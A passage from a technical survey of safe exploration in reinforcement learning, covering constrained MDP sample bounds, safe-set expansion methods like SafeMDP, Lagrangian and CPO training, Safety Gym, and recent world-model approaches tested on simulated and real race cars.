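These figures are numbers of episodes, and they match the known lower bounds, so exploring adds little to the data needed. However, "zero violation" here applies only to the mixture policy that the agent returns at the end. During training the agent can exceed the budget, and Liu, Li and Yang bound only the weak total. The algorithm also needs a very large amount of computation. For strict feasibility, it solves a planning problem on the order of H⁶/(ζ⁴ε²) times before each episode, or about 100 million times in the example above.

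A small margin also increases the number of samples needed in other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) has a factor of 1/ζ² in its sample bound for strict feasibility when performance is a long-run average. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) defines the margin by the constraint with the least room, so a policy that is well within two budgets and barely within a third still has a small margin.

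### When safety seems to cost nothing

The title of Huang and colleagues' paper appears to contradict these results. They study reward-free exploration, in which the agent explores without any reward and must later find a good policy for whatever reward it is given. Their method, SWEET, must stay within a cost budget in every exploration episode.

SWEET runs a safe baseline until its estimate of the baseline's cost is precise enough. Then, among the policies whose estimated cost plus an allowance for uncertainty fits the budget, it runs the one with the greatest uncertainty. It stops when that uncertainty is small. The agent also learns about forbidden policies, because any policy becomes permitted when mixed with enough of the baseline. Its uncertainty about a forbidden policy can exceed its uncertainty about the mixture only by a limited factor, which grows as the margin shrinks.

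Without a safety constraint, the best known number of episodes for problems with a finite number of states is proportional to HS²A/ε². When the constraint applies only during exploration, SWEET needs

$$\frac{HS^2A}{\Delta^2}\Big(\frac1{\varepsilon^2}+\frac1{\kappa^2}\Big)$$

where Δ is now the largest margin that any policy has and κ is the baseline's margin. Both are on a scale where an episode's total cost is at most 1. For high accuracy (small ε), the second term in the brackets hardly matters, and safety multiplies the data needed by 1/Δ².

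Huang and colleagues say their rates match those without constraints "up to some constant factors", and 1/Δ² is one of those constants. In a ten-step problem, a margin of 1 corresponds to Δ = 0.1, so the constant is 100, as large as the gap between relaxed and strict feasibility for the same margin. If the later task has its own constraint and an equally small margin, the total factor rises to 10,000.

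The two results do not conflict, because Huang and colleagues hold the margin fixed when they find that safety does not change the dependence on accuracy or on the numbers of states and actions. Vaswani and colleagues show what happens as the margin shrinks. Reward-free exploration also needs many samples even without a safety constraint, because the agent has to learn about every policy that a future reward might favour. Its best known rate grows with S², compared with S when the agent knows the reward.

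SWEET also starts with a safe baseline, which may take effort to obtain. Huang and colleagues suggest using an existing rule-based controller, imitating an expert, or training a policy to reduce its cost until it fits the budget. That training could itself exceed the budget unless it takes place in a simulator.

### Limits on every step

A budget for a whole episode lets the agent use more of it at some steps and less at others, which is sometimes what the designer wants. Kitamura and colleagues give the example of a drone, which can use a lot of energy for a short time as long as it doesn't drain its battery. A limit on each step suits harm that the agent can't undo by being careful later.

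Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, add up the excess cost at each step, and lower costs in other steps or episodes do not offset it. If the limit is 0.5 per step, a step that costs 0.9 followed by one that costs 0.1 counts as an excess of 0.4, although the average is 0.5. In their setting, an action is also unsafe if it can lead to a state with no safe action, even when its own cost is low.

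The SVAE algorithm needs no safe baseline. It treats each action as safe until the data show otherwise, so it breaks the limit while it learns. The total excess over the limit grows no faster than H√(SAK), apart from an additive constant and logarithmic factors. If every unsafe action exceeds the limit by at least Δ_c, the main term falls to SAH/Δ_c, and the total grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes.

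The number of trials needed to rule out an action depends on how far its average cost exceeds the limit. If the limit is 0.5, an action that costs 0.6 takes about 1/0.1², or 100, trials (ignoring constants), and one that costs 0.51 takes about 10,000. An action with a low immediate cost can also take about 10,000 trials if it leads 1% of the time to a state whose only action costs 0.6, because the agent needs about 100 visits to that state.

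Constraints can also make learning easier. Suppose one action leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, while another always leads to a state worth 6. The first action's return has a variance of 25, so the agent needs many trials to estimate its value. If the constraint forbids that action, the rest of the problem is predictable. The main term in SVAE's regret bound is proportional to the square root of the highest return variance among safe policies, so it vanishes when their returns are certain.

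The agent still has to find out which actions are forbidden. Zuo and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this in general, even when every safe policy has a perfectly predictable return.

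## Which states can a safe explorer never visit?

A cost budget allows an agent to run a dangerous policy now and then, as long as its average cost stays low. When a single mistake can destroy a robot, designers instead require the agent to avoid unsafe states at every step, with high probability. The agent must also avoid states that are harmless in themselves but leave it no safe way out. A car travelling too fast towards a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer brake in time. A rover at the bottom of a crater may be undamaged but unable to climb out. The agent therefore has to judge a state by what it could do from there, before visiting it for the first time.

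### Safety as the ability to return

Most exploration methods assume that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. A helicopter that has crashed can't. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, drop the assumption and define safety as the ability to get home. Their agent has a belief β, which gives a probability to each possible set of dynamics P. It explores until someone recalls it at a random time T, when it is in state S_T. Its exploration policy is safe at level δ if there is a return policy with

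$$\mathbb E_{P\sim\beta}\big[\Pr(\text{the agent gets home from } S_T)\big]\ge\delta$$

A list of safe states could not replace this definition. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that repeatedly visits a state and comes straight back is safe at a level of 0.8, while an agent that stays in that state and keeps repeating another action is certain to reach a dead end. The agent also needs a single return policy that works even though it doesn't know which environment it is in. If the way home is through one door in half of the possible environments and through another in the rest, a way home always exists, but the agent doesn't know which door to take.

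Unfortunately, deciding whether a policy meets the definition is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. The proof builds on 3SAT, a puzzle that gives a list of conditions, each satisfied if at least one of three statements is true, and asks whether all the conditions can hold at once. In the exploration version, the way home has a checkpoint for each condition, and each checkpoint has three doors that open only if the matching statement is true. The agent considers every combination of true and false equally likely. It has some chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast test for safety would also solve 3SAT. (An agent that never leaves home is always safe here. The construction therefore shows that it is hard to check a given policy, whereas the theorem speaks of deciding whether any safe policy exists.)

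### A stricter test that is easy to compute

Replacing the possible environments with their average would make the problem easy but can be badly misleading. Suppose the way home crosses a square the agent hasn't seen, and in one out of five possible environments that square is too high to climb. The true chance of return is 0.8, but in the average environment each attempt to climb succeeds with probability 0.8, so an agent that keeps trying always gets home.

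Moldovan and Abbeel keep the average environment but add a penalty for uncertain transitions:

$$\sigma(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\mathbb E_{P\sim\beta}\big[\min\{0,\;P(s'\mid s,a)-\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\}\big]$$

where P̄ is the average. For the unseen square, σ is −2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.32 per attempt. The value v of standing in front of it then satisfies v = 0.8 + 0.2v − 0.32, which gives v = 0.6. They prove that this value never exceeds the true chance of return, so a policy that passes the stricter test is safe. The price is that an agent with a required level of 0.7 would refuse this trip, although its real chance of getting home is 0.8. The computation has two stages: find the best return policy, then solve a constrained MDP that maximises exploration bonuses while keeping the expected value of v, with penalties, at δ or above.

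They tested the method in grid worlds where each square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop down any cliff but can climb only one unit at a time. When it reaches a square, it sees the heights of the neighbouring squares, and it earns a larger bonus for moves that reveal more heights. In one grid, the bonuses were much higher to the east, but one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would have blocked the way back. An agent with a required safety level of 1 explored elsewhere, while an agent with a low enough required level went east.

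Caution did not reduce exploration overall. In randomly generated grids, the safe agent uncovered more squares than ordinary explorers, because those got stuck. Moldovan and Abbeel found the same in a simulation of a rover on two square kilometres of Martian terrain. They measured how much the rover learned by the fall in the entropy of its height map:

| Required chance of return | Fall in entropy |
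|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover with no safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater. The safe rovers explored less when the requirement was stricter, and a level of 1 was impossible to meet.

### How a safe set grows from a seed

An agent can judge a state before visiting it only if it has some reason to think that neighbouring states are alike. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) assumes that each state has a safety value, which changes by at most L, the Lipschitz constant, per unit of distance. The agent must keep this value at or above a threshold h. It knows the dynamics, which are deterministic, but has to learn the safety values from noisy measurements. It starts in a seed, a small set of states known to be safe.

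Their algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a new state s to the set that the agent may visit if it passes three tests:

1. Some state s′ already in the set satisfies l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h, where l is a lower confidence bound on the safety value and d is distance.
2. The agent can move to s in one step from the set.
3. From s, the agent can get back to the set through states that pass the first test.

The confidence bounds come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions become less certain further from the data. Among the states that might help enlarge the set, the agent visits the one whose safety value is most uncertain, measures that value and repeats the tests.

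Consider a rover on a straight track, with a threshold of 0 and L = 0.5 per metre. Its starting position has a safety value of 1, so it can certify everything up to 1/0.5 = 2 metres away. Suppose the true value falls by 0.25 per metre, reaching 0 at 4 metres. The rover drives to the edge of what it has certified, measures and extends the limit:

| Position | Safety value | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|
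| 0 m | 1.000 | 2.00 m |
| 2 m | 0.500 | 3.00 m |
| 3 m | 0.250 | 3.50 m |
| 3.5 m | 0.125 | 3.75 m |

Each trip halves the remaining distance to the true boundary because L is twice the actual slope. If the rover must allow for a measurement error of 0.05, it will never certify anything beyond 3.8 metres, where the safety value is also 0.05.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeMDP never visits an unsafe state and eventually certifies every state that any algorithm could certify from the same seed, given L and the measurement accuracy. They tested it on a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars with a hill the rover couldn't climb and a crater it couldn't leave. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. A version without the return test soon got stuck, and one with the return test but no check for safe slopes attempted an unsafe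 move at the crater's edge.

SafeMDP is designed to map the whole safe set, including parts that don't matter for the reward. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, save measurements by checking only the states that a reward-seeking algorithm selects. This makes exploration faster but doesn't increase the number of states the explorer can safely reach.

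### Regions behind an unsafe gap

If the safety value on the track is negative between 4 and 6 metres and positive beyond that, the rover will never certify the far side. A near-side position with a safety value high enough to certify the 7-metre mark would also certify every position in between, including the unsafe ones, which cannot happen if L is valid. On open ground the rover might find a way round, but only if the route is safe by a wide enough margin to certify.

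A rover on a track loses nothing by staying on its side of the gap, since even with perfect knowledge it would have to drive through the gap to reach the other side. An agent that could jump across does lose reward. Suppose the positions are instead controller settings, such as how strongly a drone corrects its tilt. An engineer who knew all the safety values could choose 7 directly. If the best setting below the gap earns 5 per episode and the best one above it earns 8, the safe learner gives up 3 in every episode. This limit is permanent, unlike the cap that a cost budget places on exploration, which rises as the agent learns.

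*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) reports that safe regions separated by gaps occur in practice, for example among the settings of controllers for linear systems. Its method crosses a gap by monitoring the robot while it tries an uncertified policy. If the robot nears the edge of the region from which a backup policy can rescue it, the backup takes over. The agent first has to learn where that region ends, and the danger has to develop slowly enough for the backup to work. *GoSafe* demonstrates the method on a real pendulum mounted on a rotating arm.

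An agent can also use data from a related task to reach a separate safe region. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that rely on a Gaussian process alone, without a separate L. Far from any data, such a model returns its default prediction. If that prediction equals the safety threshold, the model gives an unfamiliar point a 50% chance of being safe, but a typical rule requires about 98%. In the paper's example with ten measurements, the agent can't certify any point more than 0.563 from the nearest measurement, and the second safe region is over 0.7 away.

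That distance grows slowly with more data. With 100 measurements, the same formula gives about 0.72, so the formula alone doesn't prove that the agent can never certify the second region. In the example, though, the certified area hardly changed as the agent collected more data. When Li and colleagues added measurements from a similar function, the agent could certify the second region without first crossing the gap.

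### An equilibrium between knowledge and access

SafeMDP assumes that the agent knows where its actions lead. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) assume that the agent initially knows only a set of possible next states for each state and action. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs in which every state is safe and every possible next state is also in the zone. An agent can therefore remain safe indefinitely by staying in the zone, even if it can't return home.

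Their method, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), alternates between two steps:

1. Find the largest feasible zone, given everything the agent still considers possible.
2. Observe every transition in that zone, and use these observations to rule out possible transitions elsewhere.

The second step needs a Lipschitz constant, L, for the dynamics, which limits how far apart the results of two similar actions can be. For example, an agent on a line of numbered squares has an action meant to hold it still, and squares above 4 are unsafe. The agent has seen the action work on square 3, but on square 4 it initially considers any result from 2 to 6 possible. With L = 1, the result must lie within one square of 3, which leaves 2 to 4, so the agent adds the action to the zone. With L = 2, a result of 5 remains possible, so the agent can't safely take the action.

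Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks and the uncertainty never grows, and that the two are in equilibrium once neither changes. After that, further exploration from the same starting knowledge can't enlarge the zone. They also prove that some form of continuity is necessary, because otherwise the agent could learn nothing about the outside from data collected inside the zone. The zone at equilibrium can still be smaller than the largest one under the true dynamics. If the true zone has separate parts, the agent will probably stay in the part where it started unless someone restarts it in another.

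The proofs assume deterministic dynamics, a valid L and initial possibilities that always include the true transition. Ruling out every impossible transition is NP-hard, so the practical algorithm finds only some of them. In simulations it never broke a constraint. It found 100% of the true zone for a simple moving mass, 95.78% for a unicycle avoiding an obstacle, and only 52% for a pendulum. Yang and colleagues don't know how much of the pendulum's shortfall comes from the approximation and how much from the equilibrium itself.

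For the moving mass, they also varied the assumed L:

| Assumed L | Iterations | Share of the true zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 (true value) | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

An estimate 10% too high did not reduce the final zone, but one 16% too high stopped exploration almost at once. This sharp change probably comes from the whole-number grid, where the possible distances are 1, 1.41, 2 and so on. A limit of 2.00 admits results exactly 2 away, which a limit of 1.90 excludes. Initial knowledge mattered just as much. When the agent initially knew the true dynamics only within a distance of 1 from the centre, instead of 2, it found 0.44% of the zone.

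### Faster computation, same boundary

The time needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, which is too slow for a rover with a small computer. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, September 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Its algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, stores running totals for each state, so adding a measurement takes the same time however many it already has. The algorithm assumes known deterministic dynamics, a safe seed and a known L, and it applies the same three tests as SafeMDP.

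The estimate that averages nearby measurements never becomes fully precise, because its confidence bound always includes an error of Lλ, where λ is the greatest distance at which a measurement is still included in the average. With the settings for a 20-by-20 grid, Lλ is 0.08, so the bound can't fall below that. It is about 0.14 after ten nearby measurements and about 0.10 after 100.

Murali and colleagues prove that the agent stays safe with high probability and ends with a near-optimal policy. However, "near-optimal" is relative to the best policy within the certified safe space, so rewards behind a gap don't count. The guarantee is also loose. With their discount factor of 0.99, it allows a loss of just over 16, where a reward of 1 on every step would total 100.

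On a 40-by-40 grid of Martian terrain, CoLSAFE-MDP completed its exploration phase in 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 seconds for an earlier method based on Gaussian processes. CoLSAFE-MDP never entered an unsafe state, while the earlier method did so once. Murali and colleagues also report that CoLSAFE-MDP certified 1,979 safe states, nearly three times the earlier method's 674. But 1,979 can't be a count of different safe states, because the grid has only 1,600 squares and a sixth of them are unsafe. The researchers acknowledge that their algorithm needs more measurements than its rivals to expand the safe set.

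### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

The agent stops exploring too early if L is too high and can certify unsafe states if L is too low. On the track, where the safety value falls by 0.25 per metre, a rover that assumed L = 0.2 would certify everything up to 5 metres from its first measurement and could drive a metre past the boundary. No finite L is valid at a cliff edge, where safety drops suddenly.

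Even a valid L doesn't protect an agent whose confidence bounds are too narrow. For a failure probability of 5%, the formula in SafeMDP's safety theorem gives a scaling factor for these bounds of over 200,000 after 525 measurements. In the Mars experiment, Turchetta and colleagues set it to 2, because the theoretical value would have made the rover too cautious. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tested this common shortcut in SafeOpt, a widely used algorithm for tuning controller settings that applies the same certification rule. L was valid, at 10% above the steepest true slope, but 2,862 of 10,000 runs still tried an unsafe setting.

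Better formulas give valid bounds that are narrow enough to use, but they require a limit on another measure of smoothness, the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, know of no way to derive this limit from ordinary engineering knowledge, and report significant safety violations when the limit is wrong. They propose an algorithm whose safety depends only on L and a limit on measurement noise. Engineers can sometimes work out L from physics or a detailed simulation.

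Others estimate the smoothness from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this for the RKHS norm, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) adds a proof of safety for an algorithm that deliberately overestimates the norm. According to the second paper, L is about as difficult to estimate as the norm. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high L and lowering it until the agent makes reasonable progress, without going below the true value. But the agent can safely collect data only where it is already allowed to go, and the ground may be steeper elsewhere. Suppose the slope on the track is 0.25 per metre for the first 3 metres and 1 per metre after that. A rover at the 3-metre mark that estimated L from its own measurements would certify another metre as safe, but it would leave the safe region after 25 centimetres.

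## How well do practical safe-exploration methods work?

SafeMDP and its successors check states one at a time, which is impossible for a robot that sees through a camera or has dozens of joints. Agents that use neural networks for such tasks usually have to stay within a cost budget instead. Some methods protect the agent while it learns and others only after it has finished learning. The more protective methods need more prior knowledge.

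### Putting a price on cost

The simplest method adds the price λ of a primal-dual algorithm, also called a Lagrange multiplier, to an ordinary algorithm such as PPO. PPO makes an action more likely when its advantage is positive. PPO-Lagrangian replaces that advantage with

$$A_{\text{reward}}(s,a)-\lambda\,A_{\text{cost}}(s,a)$$

so an action has to earn enough extra reward to pay for its extra cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this takes few changes to the code but that the price can oscillate.

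Suppose the budget is 25 per episode, the price starts at zero, and each unit of cost above or below the budget changes it by 0.02. Suppose also that a steady price of 1.5 would eventually bring the agent's cost to exactly 25. Training might then go like this:

| Update | Cost per episode | Above budget | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 50 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 65 | 40 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 45 | 20 | 2.2 |
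| 4 | 25 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 15 | −10 | 2.0 |

The agent exceeds the cost budget at first because the penalty weight starts too low and each update changes the network only a little. The weight passes 1.5 at the second update but keeps rising while the cost is above budget. By the time the cost reaches 25, the weight is too high, and the agent becomes more cautious than it needs to be.

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) compare the ordinary update of the Lagrange multiplier to a controller that responds only to accumulated error. They add a term for the current overrun and another for how fast the cost is changing. If the cost jumps from 10 to 20, the ordinary update lowers the multiplier by 0.1, because 20 is still under the limit. A rate-of-change term with the same coefficient adds 0.2, so the multiplier rises before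 the agent exceeds the limit. Their method set a new state of the art on Safety Gym, the benchmark described below.

The accumulated term can still cause problems early in training. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that it grows quickly when the budget is tight and the first policy is unsafe, and replaces the sum with a running average. In the table, the overruns still sum to 110 after the fourth update, although the current overrun is zero. A running average that moves halfway to each new value would have peaked at 32.5 and fallen to 13 by then.

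None of these changes lets the agent identify an unsafe policy in advance. The penalty responds to costs the agent has already incurred, so the method aims for a safe final policy but doesn't guarantee safety during training.

### Limiting each policy update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) tries to keep every policy within budget, including those it uses while learning. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, designed it to work as follows:

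1. Run the current policy and estimate how small changes to the network would affect reward and cost.
2. Choose the change with the highest predicted reward that keeps the predicted cost within budget. The change must also stay inside a trust region, which limits how far the action probabilities can move.
3. If no change in the trust region meets the budget, ignore the reward and take a step that lowers the cost.

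CPO calculates a new price at every update, so it doesn't carry over a price that past overruns have pushed too high. But its predictions are reliable only for small changes, and its guarantee allows the new policy to exceed the budget by up to

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where δ is the size of the trust region and ε is the new policy's largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the permitted overrun is 140. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100, so in this case the guarantee rules out nothing. The practical algorithm also approximates the update and estimates costs from samples.

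The experiments were more convincing than the bound. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in a circle that extended beyond a safe zone, or to collect apples while avoiding bombs. They used five seeds for a simple point robot and ten for a four-legged robot and a humanoid. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit in every task. Unconstrained agents exceeded the limits, so the limits did restrict the robots' behaviour.

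A primal-dual agent usually met the safety limit by the end of training but exceeded it along the way. In one task, the four-legged robot roughly met the constraint until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. Its violations then grew faster than the penalty weight could adjust. Starting the weight at 1,000 kept the point robot safe but substantially reduced its return. Fixed penalties were also hard to set. With a penalty of 1, the four-legged robot far exceeded the limit, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

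### What Safety Gym changed

CPO's advantage did not carry over to a larger set of tasks. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated environments in which robots reach goals, press buttons and push boxes while avoiding hazards. Its main benchmark has 18 environments, whose layouts change every episode so that agents can't memorise a safe route. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei were surprised to find that CPO did worse there than Lagrangian methods. C-TRPO, a later, related method, builds the constraint into the measure of distance that defines the trust region. According to *CSPO* (2026), this makes updates near the limit cautious but stable, though C-TRPO still needs a recovery step when its policy becomes unsafe.

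Safety Gym also changed how researchers measure safety. Ray and colleagues recommended reporting the average cost over all of training as well as the final policy's reward and cost. By the training average, an agent that crashes a thousand times before it learns to drive safely scores worse than one that crashes ten times. But the average doesn't distinguish ten brief contacts with a hazard from ten consecutive steps inside it. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) therefore proposes a measure based on the largest number of consecutive costly steps.

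### Backup policies that take over

A safety filter checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces any that look unsafe. It protects the agent during training if the check is right and the replacement is safe. Engineers can add a filter to almost any learning algorithm, but *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) warns that filters can make exploration arbitrarily bad. For example, a filter that brakes near every obstacle might prevent a car from ever finding a way around one.

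*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safe-exploration algorithm called SOOPER. It starts with a safe baseline policy, which may come from a simulator or recorded data. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the baseline. If the total reaches the budget, SOOPER takes the baseline's action instead.

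Suppose a car has an undiscounted cost budget of 10 and has already used 4. If the pessimistic estimate for a turn is 5, the total is 9 and the car may turn, but if the estimate is 7, the total is 11 and the baseline takes over. The car can therefore try things the baseline would avoid, as long as the baseline could still finish the episode within budget.

The agent does much of its learning in a model of the environment, where it can crash without doing damage. Whenever the baseline would take over, the simulated episode ends and the agent receives a cautious estimate of what the baseline would earn from there. The agent learns to avoid a takeover if it can safely do better. When Wendl and colleagues combined the same takeover rule with CRPO, a constrained algorithm, the agent stayed safe but learned more slowly and performed worse, so how well the agent learns depends on the rest of the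 algorithm.

A useful baseline can also help an agent learn faster. In a navigation task with a goal half the usual size, Wendl and colleagues compared a baseline trained on the larger goal with a hand-written policy that brakes. The agent with the braking policy stayed within budget but learned more slowly. It also used a different rule for when to intervene, so the backup may not explain the whole difference. Agents that started from scratch did not learn the task in the 200 episodes allowed, even with a backup policy to protect them.

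### World models that assume the worst

SOOPER's pessimistic estimate comes from a world model, a learned model that predicts the results of the agent's actions. As with EDE's output heads, disagreement between several networks can indicate where the model's predictions may be wrong.

Suppose the safety budget is 25 and five networks predict that a new policy will have a safety cost of 12, 15, 18, 20 and 29. An agent that used only the average, 18.8, would try the policy. A pessimistic agent would reject it because one prediction exceeds the budget. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, where their algorithm, SBSRL, requires a policy to meet the budget in every sampled model. ActSafe and SOOPER instead increase the predicted cost by a penalty for disagreement among the models. In all three, pessimism is meant to protect the agent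 throughout learning, starting with its first real episode, and the agent can try more policies as the models come to agree.

A pessimistic agent also has to collect the data that would show more policies to be safe. The three algorithms do this differently:

- ActSafe begins with a phase in which it ignores the reward. Among the policies that look safe, it runs the one whose outcome is most uncertain. Only later does it try to earn reward.
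- SOOPER adds an exploration bonus for uncertainty to the reward from the start.
- SBSRL sets a minimum amount of uncertainty that each policy must encounter. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already meets it, the agent does no extra exploring.

On a pendulum swing-up task, SBSRL reached a good policy faster than ActSafe, whether ActSafe used three or five episodes of pure exploration. ActSafe's slower learning is therefore partly due to how it explores, rather than to the safety constraint.

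### What the recent experiments found

The three algorithms began with different kinds of knowledge:

| | ActSafe | SOOPER | SBSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available at the start | 200,000 steps collected without a safety requirement | Safe baseline policy | Recorded data for calibrating the model |
| Main simulated test | Safety Gym with camera images | Five control tasks | Five control tasks |
| Runs per task | 10 | 5 | 25 |
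| Safety during later training | Far fewer violations than rivals | Within budget | Within budget |
| Hardware test | None | Race car, 5 runs | Race car, 3 runs |

The first 4% of ActSafe's 5 million training steps, or 200 episodes of 1,000 steps each, had no safety requirement. As and colleagues included this warm-up because a network with random weights can't predict danger. They suggest that it could be supervised in practice. Afterwards, ActSafe broke the budget much less than CPO and two other methods that learn a world model.

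ActSafe combines pessimism with a log barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as the predicted cost approaches the budget. Pessimism alone was not enough. When a Lagrangian method replaced the barrier, the agent failed to stay within budget throughout training, even after the same warm-up. The barrier slightly reduced performance.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER in simulated tasks that included walking, balancing a pole on a cart and driving. They trained each baseline policy under dynamics that differed from those the agent then faced. SOOPER stayed within budget in all five tasks, and its final reward was at least as high as that of every other method that did. In a further test, they replaced the simulator with 2 million recorded steps from a Safety Gym task. SOOPER again stayed within budget and improved on its baseline.

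On hardware, SOOPER drove a small remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres to reach a goal. The controller chose an action 60 times a second. Starting from a policy trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward while keeping the measured cost within budget.

Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL on a similar car. They first collected 25,000 steps with a safe but mediocre policy, then let the agent learn for 75 episodes in each of three runs. The safety constraint limited the kinetic energy lost in collisions but allowed light contact with the tyres. SBSRL improved on the initial policy and stayed within the limit, while a version that used only the average of its networks' predictions of this loss lost more energy in collisions. In simulation, SBSRL also stayed within its safety limit and obtained more reward than the other safe methods, including SOOPER. However,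 the recorded data for those simulated tests could come from an unsafe policy, so the tests assessed safety only after data collection.

The car results are encouraging but can't show that violations are very rare. Both papers report costs averaged over runs, which can hide an overrun in a single run. Even if none of SBSRL's 225 real episodes had exceeded the budget, that would be weak evidence against a 1% violation rate, because 225 independent episodes at that rate would include no violations about 10% of the time.

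### How far the guarantees apply

Each of the three papers proves that, with high probability, its algorithm keeps the expected cost within budget in every episode. The proofs assume random noise of a known form, a safe policy to start from, and a known limit on how complex the dynamics are. This complexity is measured by the RKHS norm, which Fiedler and colleagues could not derive from ordinary engineering knowledge.

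ActSafe comes closest to its theory when it uses Gaussian processes instead of neural networks. In ten-episode tests on a pendulum and a pole on a cart, it incurred no safety cost during exploration. Even this version only approximates the algorithm in the proof, which is difficult to implement when states and actions are continuous. The theorem does not cover the version that works from camera images, because that version uses neural networks and begins with a warm-up period without safety protection.

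SOOPER's theorem also requires the baseline's expected cost from every state to be no higher than that of the best permitted policy. This is a much stronger condition than safety from the usual starting position, and it would be hard to check on a real car. The tested version uses neural networks, and no theorem shows that they always disagree where they are wrong, though Wendl and colleagues report that their disagreement was a reliable sign of error in practice. SOOPER also stayed within budget when they added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions ranging from −1 to 1, which their theory does not model.

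The gap is easiest to measure for SBSRL. Its theorem needs enough sampled models for at least one of them to be close to the true dynamics everywhere. If each independent sample has probability p of being close enough, the chance that at least one of M samples is close is

$$1-(1-p)^M$$

The tests with Gaussian processes used 30 samples, which gives 95% confidence only if p is at least 9.5%. With five samples, p would have to be at least 45%. The hardware version used five neural networks, which aren't the kind of samples the theorem requires. Vignola and colleagues call it "an empirical heuristic" and say the theorems do not apply to it.

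The main tests with Gaussian processes also used a faster sampling method that the theory doesn't cover. In a separate comparison, the sampling method from the proof produced no violations either, but it too used 30 samples instead of the number the proof requires. The evidence for safety in the car test is therefore experimental rather than theoretical.

### How much reward and time safety costs

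The reward gap between a safe-exploration method and an unconstrained agent includes reward that no agent could earn within the safety budget. Comparing the method with an agent that has the same budget but may exceed it during training isolates the reward lost by obeying the budget while learning.

LAMBDA, a baseline in the ActSafe experiments, learns a world model and enforces the safety budget with a Lagrangian method. ActSafe obtained slightly less reward than LAMBDA with Safety Gym's point robot and moderately less with the more complex Doggo robot, but its safety costs with the point robot were much lower. On the pendulum, ActSafe also ended with a lower reward than both OPAX, an unconstrained exploration method, and a version of itself without pessimism.

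The loss in performance depends partly on how cautious the designer makes the agent. Wendl and colleagues varied the weight of SOOPER's uncertainty penalty in the task of swinging up a pole on a cart. Higher weights kept the agent within its safety budget more consistently but reduced performance. The reduction was not large, unlike in the CPO experiments where the penalty for constraint violations started at 1,000.

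In a harder version of the cart task, the safe agent, ActSafe, learned faster than the unconstrained one, OPAX. Each agent earned a reward only with the pole upright and the cart near the centre, and ActSafe's safety constraint also kept the cart near the centre. ActSafe found a good policy after a million steps of exploration, while OPAX needed 1.25 million and broke the constraint while exploring. According to As and colleagues, ActSafe reached the rewarding states sooner because it had a smaller region to search. A constraint that kept the cart away from those states would have slowed learning.

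Safety and reward also overlapped when a simulated humanoid had to walk through a field of poles. The cost counted collisions and falls, and the reward depended on forward speed, so a fall raised the cost and lowered the reward. ActSafe had far fewer violations than OPAX and earned a competitive reward.

The race-car experiments can't show how much reward the agent lost to the safety constraints, because neither paper reports a run with an unconstrained agent on the real car. SOOPER doubled the reward only relative to a deliberately cautious baseline. The learning curves also leave out much of the work that made safe learning possible, such as building a simulator or collecting the first 25,000 steps of driving.

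## Does safe exploration leave an agent less robust?

A safety constraint limits what an agent can learn as well as the reward it can get. Exploration helps in new conditions partly because the agent gets into bad states during training and learns how to get out of them. If a constraint keeps the agent away from those states, it may not have learned how to recover when a fault or a change in the dynamics puts it in one after deployment.

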